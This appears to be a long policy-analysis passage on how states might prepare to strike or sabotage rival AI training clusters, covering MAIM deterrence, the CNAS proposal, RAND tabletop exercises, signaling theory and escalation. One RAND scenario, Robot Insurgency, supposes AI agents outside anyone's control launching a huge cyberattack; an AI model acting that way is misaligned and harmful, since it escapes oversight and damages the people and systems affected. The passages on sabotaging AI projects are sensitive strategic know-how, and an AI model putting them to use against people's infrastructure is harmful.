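The largest known change of plan is in the Emirates. In 2025, the government announced a 10-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI firm G42 and built with American companies. Officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran's attacks started. Four people told Reuters that the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and electronic jamming against drones, and will probably include blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

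Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. The first phase, the $30 billion Stargate UAE, is expected to continue on its original site with added protection. Iran has shown that it knows where this site is, so dispersal will mainly protect later phases.

Each of these measures has drawbacks. Spreading the chips over several sites reduces the loss from one attack, but the operator then needs fast links between the sites to train one large model and has more places to guard. A data center inside a mountain would pose the same problem for an attacker as Fordow did, but it would be slower and more expensive to build. The Next Web reported other proposals, including building outside the country.

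Russia has so far relied more on the owners to protect their facilities. In May the Carnegie Endowment reported that the Finance Ministry had refused to let large businesses deduct the cost of drone defenses from their taxes. A decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in August lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. After the Yandex strikes, the digital development ministry began discussing with the Defense Ministry how to protect the sites. The Sberbank site that drones hit was still under construction, though some Russian commentators cited the bank's uninterrupted service as proof that its data centers were better protected.

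Yandex also changed its terms of service on October 10 to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes. Its customers therefore have more reason to pay for a copy of their data somewhere else, which is how most of Amazon's customers recovered. Neither company can rule out more attacks. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

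## What preparation to strike training clusters would require

Iran and Ukraine attacked data centers during wars, with drones they already had. A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI breakthrough in peacetime would have to prepare more deliberately, and analysts have debated since 2025 whether governments will. The weapon would be easier to provide than it was for the strike on Fordow, but the target would be much harder to understand.

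### The MAIM argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later defended the idea and restated the reasoning behind it. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might even make its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. The rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The leading state would expect this and so have a reason to slow down or negotiate.

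The danger would be greatest during what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A lead of a few months could then grow into an overwhelming one. They describe sabotage as preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program, but by RAND's definitions, the sabotage would usually be preventive.

The argument depends on several steps that could each fail. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, supposes that the United States is ahead and estimates three probabilities:

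- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70 percent.
- If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months: 60 percent.
- If both happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60 percent.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). They are one analyst's judgments, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail. Delaney also suggests that people who want MAIM to work should support contingency war plans, because leaders might suddenly decide to halt a rival's project.

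### What the CNAS report recommends

The best-known proposal for American preparation concerns the opposite case, in which China is ahead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it on August 27, 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration.

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes considers a world in which AGI exists or is about to, without predicting when it will arrive. He follows the US-China rivalry through four phases, in which both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. He also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. If he is right, a state has less reason to attack to stop a rival from building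 it.

Only one of the nine recommendations deals directly with stopping China. It calls for an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. Others call for better tracking of AI progress, diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Stokes also writes in the report that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, as quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). He calls strikes the most dangerous option for intervention and the one most likely to lead to war, according to a French translation in Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*.

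At an online event the following week, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to a South China Morning Post story excerpted on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*. In military terms, he was asking them to begin the first part of target development.

Stokes recommended an exercise and some intelligence work, though he also treated a preventive strike as an option the government should study. The headlines went further. The Post's was "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first." An AI-generated entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the strikes as a proposal rather than an option to consider. By September 11, the headline of Collins's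 *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) presented the bombing as Stokes's own advice.

### Targets: which project, how close, and what would survive

Large data centers are costly to conceal, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out. But a planner would also need to know which project matters, how close it is to a breakthrough, and whether destroying the building would stop it.

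Planners would have to identify which project to strike. An enrichment plant has one main function, and nuclear work can leave radioactive traces that inspectors recognize. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker points out that AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of facilities around the world. The same chips can run a bank's software one month and train a model the next. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) reports that China announced plans in 2024 for more than 300 data centers that combine commercial and defense functions. The most important project might occupy one of them, part of one, or several.

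Planners would need to know how close a lab is to AGI, and published test scores are an unreliable guide. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) reports that experts who met to discuss the risks of AGI considered benchmark-based definitions poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or change military outcomes. Outsiders would struggle to answer those questions because leading labs have stronger models than the ones they release. An intelligence agency would probably need a source inside the lab or access to its networks.

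Even a good detection method would produce many false alarms, because few projects are ever close to a breakthrough. Suppose an agency watches 20 projects, one of which is months from a breakthrough. The agency flags that project 90 percent of the time, but it also flags each of the other 19 projects 10 percent of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so only about a third of its warnings will be correct (0.9 / 2.8 = 32 percent). By contrast, the analysts who studied Fordow could spend years on one suspicious mountain.

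Destroying a training cluster might not destroy the models trained there, because a trained model is a set of files. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that data, unlike data centers, can be moved relatively easily. Once a model is finished, its owner can keep copies in several places and run it on whatever chips remain. Someone else may also have a copy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, given the security at the time they wrote. An attacker would therefore have to consider copies in third countries as well as the developer's own.

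An attack does even less damage if the developer uses distributed training, which divides one training run among several data centers connected by fast links. Suppose a run has 100 days left and uses five equal data centers. If an attack destroys one, and the others have a recent copy of the unfinished model, they can continue at 80 percent of the original speed and finish in 125 days, a delay of 25 days. The delay could be longer if the remaining data centers work poorly without the lost one, or shorter if the developer can rent more chips.

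The rival government could also give the damaged project other companies' chips. In another hypothetical case, a country has 100 units of computing power and its leading developer uses 30. An attack destroys 60 units, including all 30 of the developer's. If the government then gives the developer 90 percent of the surviving 40 units, the developer has 36, six more than before the attack. Other companies and their customers would suffer badly, but the project the attacker feared might speed up if the developer had kept copies of its work.

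An attacker could get around this by destroying far more data centers, or the factories that make the chips. That would be much closer to a general war and would do far more harm to civilians.

An attack would also be most effective before the evidence of danger is strongest. Early in a training run, the developer may have few useful copies of the model and may depend on one large cluster, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. By the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the model is largely trained and its files may already be elsewhere. A leader would have to choose between striking on a forecast and striking too late to do the most damage. Fordow posed a milder version of this problem because enriched uranium can be moved but not copied.

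### Forces: a target inside a nuclear power

When American bombers reached Fordow in June 2025, Israel had already spent more than a week attacking Iran's air defenses, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Most American and Chinese data centers will be inside their own countries' borders, which will protect them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks," according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. An attacker would have to get through a major military power's defenses that no earlier campaign had weakened, and then face retaliation.

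Preparing for China's retaliation would probably take longer than moving the strike force. The build-up against Iran in 2026 took 45 days, and Iran still damaged American bases. China could threaten many more bases, ships and allied cities, and the war with Iran has already depleted the American stock of interceptors. A president who insisted on restoring that stock before striking might wait years.

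No deployment could remove the risk of nuclear retaliation, and governments can't measure that risk in days of preparation. An attacker could complete all its preparations and still have to decide whether to accept it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the fear of escalation might deter the attack. A leader might rather risk a rival's dominance than nuclear war, particularly if the intelligence were doubtful.

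A long build-up would also help the defender. Yandex moved three supercomputers within 18 days of the first Ukrainian strike, and copying a model is much easier than moving the machines. If an attacker took another 45 days to assemble its forces, the developer could copy its models elsewhere and perhaps move some of the chips. The attacker could instead rely on long-range forces that are always ready, but it would have less protection against retaliation.

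States could instead use cyberattacks, which require no ships or aircraft. Stokes argues that states already partly accept cyberattacks as normal behavior short of war. CNAS (2025) found that sophisticated cyber operations still take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, but suggested that capable AI could remove much of this delay. AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks since then, so the work may already be faster. But a cluster's operator can also use AI to find and fix the vulnerabilities an attacker would use, which would make hidden access even less dependable.

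### Weapons: no long wait while the buildings stay above ground

Most data centers stand on the surface. Drones put several out of operation in the Gulf and Russia, which is consistent with Stokes's remark about conventional munitions. For targets like these, an attacker would not face the years of waiting that the GBU-57 required.

Damaging the building that houses a training cluster would not necessarily delay the model, which is the attacker's aim. For a century, militaries have had weapons that can damage a large building, but Yandex's supercomputers reportedly survived the strikes on their buildings. Better weapons would not stop a developer from continuing with copies of the model, distributed training or chips borrowed from other companies.

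The long wait could return if developers put their clusters underground. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this difficult because the largest data centers need so much space and produce so much heat. Hardening them would also take time and money that developers could otherwise spend on competing. The Emirates are nevertheless considering it for part of their planned campus, and a state that had already lost a data center might accept the expense. Delaney lists hardened sites and distributed training as measures for people who want the United States to race ahead despite threats of sabotage.

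If a rival did start tunneling, it would need years to finish a site on the scale of the largest clusters, and satellites would probably see the work. The attacker could use those years to develop a weapon, as the United States did while Iran was building Fordow. But the weapon might not be ready before the site is. The first GBU-57s arrived about five years after Iran is usually thought to have started digging, even though their development had begun before then.

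A developer might also use many smaller buildings instead of tunnels. Each would be easy to destroy, but the attacker would have to find and understand all of them. This would probably cost the developer less than tunneling, and it would give the attacker more work in studying targets rather than in preparing weapons.

### Rehearsal: practising the decision first

Bomber crews could practise an attack on a building above ground much as they practise for other targets. But no leader has had to decide whether another country's AI project justified a strike, so the first rehearsals would have to involve officials weighing the evidence they might see.

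RAND has run exercises of this kind, called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes them as two-hour tabletop exercises for 10 to 16 people. In the reported runs, players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator acts as the national security adviser. The players receive reports about a crisis, question an expert, discuss options and advise the president on a response. They then play a second turn with new information. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups. Notetakers record what each group wanted to know and which plans it lacked.

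The scenario closest to Stokes's proposal is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. In the first turn, players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support, saying that its own system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI. Players must judge a rival's plans and a domestic company's claims at the same time, as a real president would have to.

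Players disagreed less about the options than about the facts that would justify them:

| What players had to judge | How it affected their advice |
|---|---|
| Whether the technical claims were true | They could not tell how much time they had without deciding this |
| Whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage | Those who thought so supported more aggressive responses and accepted more risk to stability with China |
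| Whether falling behind China was worse than losing control of AI | Those more worried about China wanted to counter its progress or speed up American work, while those more worried about safety were willing to seek an understanding with China |
| How to define AGI | The definition changed their estimate of the time left to act |

The players who expected a first-mover advantage recommended responses that would mean "short-circuiting the U.S. government's traditional processes." That would save time, but some of those processes exist to catch errors such as the false report about the Chinese ship.

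A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, tested what happens when officials do not know whom to blame. In four runs, players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. Smith and colleagues found that players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted a way to analyze AI systems quickly and noted that most of the experts work for private companies. They also wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce one.

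These exercises take little time to play. The ten runs in the two reports took about 20 hours, excluding design and analysis. Like other table-top exercises, they are limited because players know that the crisis is invented and face no real consequences for recommending the wrong response. RAND uses the exercises to discover which questions matter, and does not claim to have measured how a real government would behave.

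The exercise that Stokes recommends could also ask officials to agree in advance on what evidence would justify a strike. They might require, for example, two independent sources inside a project and proof that the project had no usable copies elsewhere. Intelligence agencies could then find out whether they could meet that standard. If they could not, the government would learn during the exercise that it should not order a strike, even if its bombers were ready.

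### Will states prepare anyway?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threats of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would keep the peace as nuclear deterrence has. They list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation credible. For example, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually tell who launched it. By their count, MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three. AI advances gradually, so a developer could make many small improvements without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. An attack might also fail, because the owner can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere.

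They also question whether states would see the danger in time. Governments currently regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as outrageous. To reverse those judgments, leaders would have to be very confident that superintelligence was close and would give its owner control over everyone else.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that preparation does not depend on leaders reaching that conclusion. They write that intelligence agencies "do not need much excuse" to spy on a rival's AI, and that military cyber units need little excuse to develop attacks on its data centers, because such work is already their job even when the stakes are low. They also object to using nuclear retaliation as the standard, because a state would sabotage a project out of fear of the result and so would not need to survive a first strike or prove who had attacked it.

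On red lines, they name the intelligence recursion as one activity that would clearly justify disruption, and they argue that threats can work without an exact threshold. For example, they note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be. But they concede that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold, which is a problem for any plan to intervene before China develops it.

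Their reply is convincing for espionage and computer access, which agencies can pursue quietly on small budgets. If the US assessment is right, Volt Typhoon's long presence in American networks is an example of a state preparing without waiting for a crisis. The reply is less convincing for an air or missile attack on a nuclear power. Such an attack would need scarce interceptors and a leader's attention, and intelligence agencies can't supply either on their own.

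Neither side settles whether the preparation would be good enough. States may well collect a lot of information about rival data centers and still not know which one matters. Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objections concern this problem, which more spies and hackers would only partly solve.

### The preparation that would take longest

No one has published an estimate in days for any of these tasks, but the evidence allows a rough comparison.

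| Preparation | What a major military already has | What could still take a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Locations of large data centers | Judging a project's abilities, finding copies and spare computing power, keeping both judgments current |
| Forces | Long-range bombers and missiles | Replacing interceptors and protecting bases and allies |
| Weapons | Ordinary bombs and missiles that can damage surface buildings | Preparing a cyber operation, or developing a new bomb if sites go underground |
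| Rehearsal | Crews used to attacking buildings, short decision exercises | Agreeing on what evidence would justify a strike |

If the clusters stay above ground, target development would probably take the longest. Restocking interceptors could also take years, but a leader could accept more risk and attack without a full stock. Without target development, the leader would not know whether the attack served any purpose. If rivals moved their main clusters deep underground, developing a new weapon to reach them might take even longer.

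Target work would also be the hardest to finish in advance. The two specialists on Fordow studied the rock and tunnels of a fixed site, so most of what they learned in 2010 was still useful in 2025. A file on an AI project would go out of date faster, because the project's abilities change with each new model and someone can copy a model in an afternoon. An agency could prepare by recruiting sources and learning how a developer works, but it would have to make the final judgment again in every crisis.

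The time available for that judgment is uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection by David Abecassis, who thinks an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. They answer that in most projections it would take months to years. If they are right, a state might have time to confirm the threat and even to repeat the 45-day build-up of early 2026. If Abecassis is right, only an almost fully prepared strike could arrive in time, and analysts might have no chance to check the warning.

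In the earlier hypothetical case, a state has 30 days from the first warning until a strike would come too late, and its forces need 1 day to carry out an order. If analysts take 25 days to confirm what the project can do and where its copies are, the leader has 4 days left to decide. Shortening the flight from a day to an hour would add less than one day, while a source already inside the lab might add two weeks.

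## What preparation would signal to rivals

A government that prepares to attack a rival's AI project may hope never to do it. If the rival notices the preparation, it might take the threat seriously and slow the project or agree to limits. It might instead conclude that the government is bluffing, or that an attack is coming whatever the rival does.

### Paying now, or paying for backing down

Any leader can threaten an attack, so a rival has little reason to believe words alone. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds of action that make a threat more believable. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops. They can also tie their hands by putting themselves in a position where they will suffer only if they back down. For example, a president who publicly vows to stop a rival's project will look weak to voters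 if the project goes ahead.

Suppose a government privately thinks that attacking would leave it 4 points worse off than letting the project continue. The numbers are invented.

| What the government does first | Result if it attacks | Result if it backs down | What it then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | 0 | Backing down |
| Spends 10 on a mobilization that doesn't improve an attack | −14 | −10 | Backing down |
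| Makes a public vow that would cost 10 to break | −4 | −10 | Attacking |
| Spends 10 on forces that improve the result of an attack by 6 | −8 | −10 | Attacking |

The money spent on the mobilization can't be recovered whether or not the government attacks, so it doesn't affect that decision. The rival can still learn from the spending, because a government that would never attack has less reason to mobilize. But if a concession is worth 20 to that government, a bluff costing 10 is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting the concession is above 50 percent. The rival should therefore treat the mobilization as strong evidence of willingness to attack only if it costs more than a bluffer would spend.

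In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who can't back down has to fight if the rival doesn't yield. Fearon leaves open why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to apply in every real crisis.

Deployments usually cost money, make an attack more likely to succeed, and embarrass a leader who brings the forces home with nothing to show for it. The build-up against Iran in early 2026 did all three. Exercises are cheaper and more common, so they reveal more about a military's abilities than about its leaders' intentions.

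A purpose-built weapon is expensive, but the government pays for most of it years before any crisis. Iran could infer from the GBU-57 that the United States cared about buried sites, but not when a president would use the bomb, since several presidents had not used it. Ordinary bombs, which would be enough against data centers above ground, reveal nothing about an attacker's plans for AI.

### Revealing a capability or keeping it usable

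Rivals can easily see some preparations and almost never see others. Anyone could follow the American tankers that flew to Europe in June 2025. Weapons programs leave traces in budgets, contracts and test ranges, though governments keep the details secret. A long-range flying exercise shows up on radar, but commandos can practise out of sight in a replica building, and officials can play through a crisis in a conference room. Target development is the hardest to see, because two specialists could study Fordow for years without Iran knowing what they had learned.

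The longest and most important part of preparing a strike on AI would probably be identifying and studying targets, which is also the part a rival would see least. The rival would mostly see ships and aircraft, whose purpose would be ambiguous. If American bombers moved to the western Pacific, Chinese leaders might well think first of Taiwan.

A government can choose to reveal more, but some capabilities stop working once the rival knows about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of their tracking ability. But a capability that stays secret can't deter anyone. If a government announces that it can find the submarines,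 the rival may not believe it without proof, and the proof may show the rival how to hide them.

Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should consider whether it has other ways to do the same job and how quickly and cheaply the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command systems. Secrecy made sense because the program was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. To prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed in 1983 that it had intercepted Soviet air-defense radio traffic. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviets would have needed a lot of time and money to change their communications.

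The later article *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that earlier scholars underrated the benefits of revealing secrets during a long peacetime rivalry. A government has time to gain political influence from the disclosure and may have time to develop a replacement for what it revealed.

A government that wants to deter a rival's AI project should keep any access it has to the developer's network secret, because that access may be unique and the developer can remove it within days of learning about it. The government can advertise its bombers and missiles, because they are plentiful and nobody can quickly move a large data center. It would therefore find it easiest to threaten a military strike, the option most likely to start a war, while concealing its ability to carry out a milder cyberattack.

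A state could try to show what a weapon can do without revealing how it works. During the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about the technology. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also favors revealing what a force can do and hiding the technical data, but adds that crews who can't practise with a very secret weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

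Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a government can also reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend money on defenses against something they only partly understand. A hint about bombing data centers might make a rival spend money on concrete instead of chips, but it might also leave the rival's chips better protected.

### Able Archer and the problem of reading an exercise

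In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually launched nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. Relations were already tense because the Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier and the United States was about to place new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Many historians have written that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

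Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, disputes this, using archives from several former Soviet allies. East German officers knew much of the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that the nuclear part did not reflect how NATO saw the real situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparation for war. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters. Soviet-bloc forces raised their alert level but ended the alert on November 9, the day the NATO scenario moved to nuclear use. Leaders who feared a hidden attack would hardly have ended the alert then.

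The Soviets were developing a computer system called RYaN to detect a surprise attack from signs such as full parking lots at Western government offices. Miles found that it was still a research project in 1983. Its developers did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. He traces much of the story that war nearly broke out to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain.

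The National Security Archive (2025) made the opposite case, publishing records that the State Department had removed from an official history. One is a 1989 memorandum by Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general who was then retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It describes an alert by the Soviet 4th Air Army that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." Two senior CIA officials confirmed in reply that Soviet air forces in Central Europe had gone to an abnormally high alert, and called the episode worrisome. After more than 75 interviews, a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried." According to a 1984 British report, the exercise was also less routine than it may have looked. NATO had changed its message formats and simulated moving its forces from normal readiness through several levels of alert.

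Miles has records of what political leaders and intelligence services discussed, while Perroots described what air units did. Both accounts could be accurate, since a commander in Central Europe could have taken precautions while the Politburo talked about the economy. Miles is more convincing on whether Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack, because the opposing case rests largely on American sources. However, some of the evidence from the Soviet side comes from later interviews with officials who may have wanted to look calm.

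The alert was dangerous even if the Politburo knew nothing about it. Perroots asked what might have happened if American forces had responded with a precautionary alert of their own. The advisory board commended him for not escalating at the time.

If Miles is right, the Soviets read the exercise correctly because they had so much evidence. They had watched similar exercises in earlier years, they had a well-placed spy, and their officers listened to the communications system NATO would have used to release nuclear weapons. The US National Security Council also had President Reagan and other senior figures stay out of the exercise, to make clear that it was only practice. If China noticed the first American exercise for an attack on AI data centers, it would have much less evidence, because it would have no earlier exercises to compare it with.

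### Whether exercises usually lead to escalation

Two statistical studies suggest that exercises seldom cause the trouble people fear. Kuo and Blankenship (2022), in *Deterrence and Restraint*, studied exercises by two or more countries from 1973 through 2003. A new one began every 8.9 days on average, or about 1,270 in all. They first modeled why states start conflicts with each other, then estimated how exercises affected the chance that a conflict would escalate. The first step matters because states may hold more exercises where relations are already bad, in which case a simple comparison would wrongly attribute escalation to the exercises.

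One study found that joint exercises in general did not escalate conflict, and that exercises between formal allies made escalation less likely. Its explanation is that an alliance lets partners restrain each other while deterring the enemy. Without an alliance, an exercise may embolden a country that mistakes it for a promise of support. Georgia took part in an exercise with several NATO members in 2008 and was at war with Russia a month later, after moving against a breakaway region.

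The other study concerns the exercises that the United States and South Korea have held since 1976. In *War Games* (2016), D'Orazio compared their dates with a database of political events that software had extracted from news reports. North Korea did not systematically step up its hostile words or actions during or near the exercises, whether they moved real forces or ran mostly on computers. But North Korea is so hostile in ordinary times that a modest reaction would be hard to detect.

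These findings would apply best to routine exercises that other governments expect. An exercise to practise destroying one particular site is much rarer, and its target has more reason to feel threatened. Governments also reschedule exercises that seem dangerous, as the United States and South Korea did around the 2018 Winter Olympics, which makes the exercises that go ahead look safer. Most importantly for AI, both studies measured hostility, so a state that responded to an exercise by quietly moving its equipment underground would count as not having escalated.

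### What the rival might do

A developer's government has several possible responses to signs of preparation, and each makes sense under different conditions.

| Response | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|
| Slow the project | The threat is believable, the government knows what would trigger an attack, and it expects to be safe if it stops |
| Negotiate | Both sides fear war or losing control of AI, and each can check whether the other keeps its promises |
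| Harden or disperse clusters | An attack seems years away, and the developer can afford higher costs and slower training |
| Hide progress | The attacker relies on evidence that the developer can conceal, such as test results and staff movements |
| Race faster | The developer can finish before the attacker is ready |
| Prepare its own strike | The attacker's clusters are just as exposed, and the government would rather delay both projects than only its own |

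A rival is most tempted to race when it can see that an attacker's preparations are under way but incomplete. If the rival needs 8 months to finish and sees that the attacker needs 12 to be ready to strike, it can work faster to protect its lead. If the attacker needs only 3, racing is unlikely to help. A slow, public build-up therefore gives the rival a reason to hurry and shows it how long it has.

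Preparation might even start a race. CNAS judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If Chinese leaders learned that the United States was ready to go to war over AGI, they might decide to invest much more in it.

If a developer hides its progress, an attacker may assume the worst, and the developer can't prove that it has slowed down even when it has. Secrecy protects a developer best when the attacker doesn't know that the project exists, which is unlikely for projects that use the largest clusters.

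If both governments prepared strikes on each other's data centers, the situation would be less dangerous than a nuclear standoff in one respect, because neither side could gain safety by striking first. Destroying a rival's data centers would leave its bombers and missiles intact, so the rival could hit the attacker's data centers the next day. Even so, each government might expect the other to attack, and they could end up destroying both countries' data centers even though neither wanted to.

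A government might also combine these responses, opening talks while its developers copy their models to new sites. The attacker would then have trouble telling whether the talks were sincere. The Emirates began redesigning their planned AI campus after actual attacks, but a credible threat could have the same effect.

### MAIM's ladder and the missing red line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, want rivals to know in advance how sabotage might escalate. They propose an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly serious steps:

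1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, degrading its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centers or threats against things unrelated to AI.

The argument is that a government hit by a cyberattack is less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war if both sides understand the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it.

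Covert sabotage fits badly with this aim. According to the same paper, training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps attackers go unnoticed. A developer that blames a failed run on faulty software receives no warning. A nervous government might also make the opposite mistake, blaming an ordinary failure on a rival and retaliating.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with many missile silos, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. Remote siting would not protect people who depend on the computers, as the outages at Yandex showed, and it might make an attack more tempting by removing one reason for restraint. They therefore also want inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from data centers running ordinary consumer services. In future, AI systems might do the inspecting and report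 only whether a site complied, to protect the owner's secrets.

One proposal is for rivals to agree not to fortify their data centers, modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Its proponents estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as a normal project, so a two-year job would take six to ten years. But staying vulnerable is a lot to ask of a state whose rival is openly preparing to attack. The state would need confidence that the rival will not strike as long as it complies with the agreement.

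A threat deters only if the target expects to be better off complying, and MAIM has trouble providing that confidence. Suppose a finished project is worth 100 to a state, a negotiated halt is worth 40, and an attack leaves it with nothing. If the state continues, it expects a 70 percent chance of attack.

| Chance of attack after stopping | Value of continuing | Value of stopping | Better choice |
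|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 1.0 × 40 = 40 | Stop |
| 40 percent | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | Continue |

The threat against continuing is the same in both rows, but in the second the state continues because stopping doesn't make it safe enough from attack. Without an agreed red line, it can't know which kinds of AI research would provoke one. This is even harder to judge if, as Hendrycks and colleagues write, a project can expect sabotage when any rival finds its risk unacceptable. If three rivals each have an independent 20 percent chance of finding the risk unacceptable, the chance that at least one does is 49 percent (1 − 0.8³).

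Hendrycks and Khoja's suggested trigger, AI systems carrying out AI research without people, is narrower than AGI, so a developer could at least know what to avoid. But outsiders would struggle to see how much of the work inside a lab people still do, so a developer that obeyed the rule would also need a way to prove it. A vague threat may still frighten a state into caution, but it gives the state less assurance that caution will prevent a strike. This problem gets worse as preparations for a strike become more visible.

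### Chinese reactions and the new incident channel

Even an early, tentative step can offend a rival. The CNAS report caused offense in China, although by Fearon's logic it was a weak signal, because it cost the US government nothing and did not commit any leader to act.

The known Chinese reactions to the report came from news sites and an expert, and no official statement is known. On September 4, 2026, the news site Guancha ran a headline calling the idea extremely reckless, a phrase taken from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who had warned of a war between two nuclear powers. The next day, Kankan News published the reaction of Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, under a headline attributing the proposal to American anxiety. A commentary on the Chinese-language site 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that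 openly discussing such attacks poisons the atmosphere.

The episode did not stop diplomacy already under way. In May, after President Trump visited Beijing, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On September 4, Chen of Reuters reported that officials were planning talks for the middle of the month. The Americans wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks.

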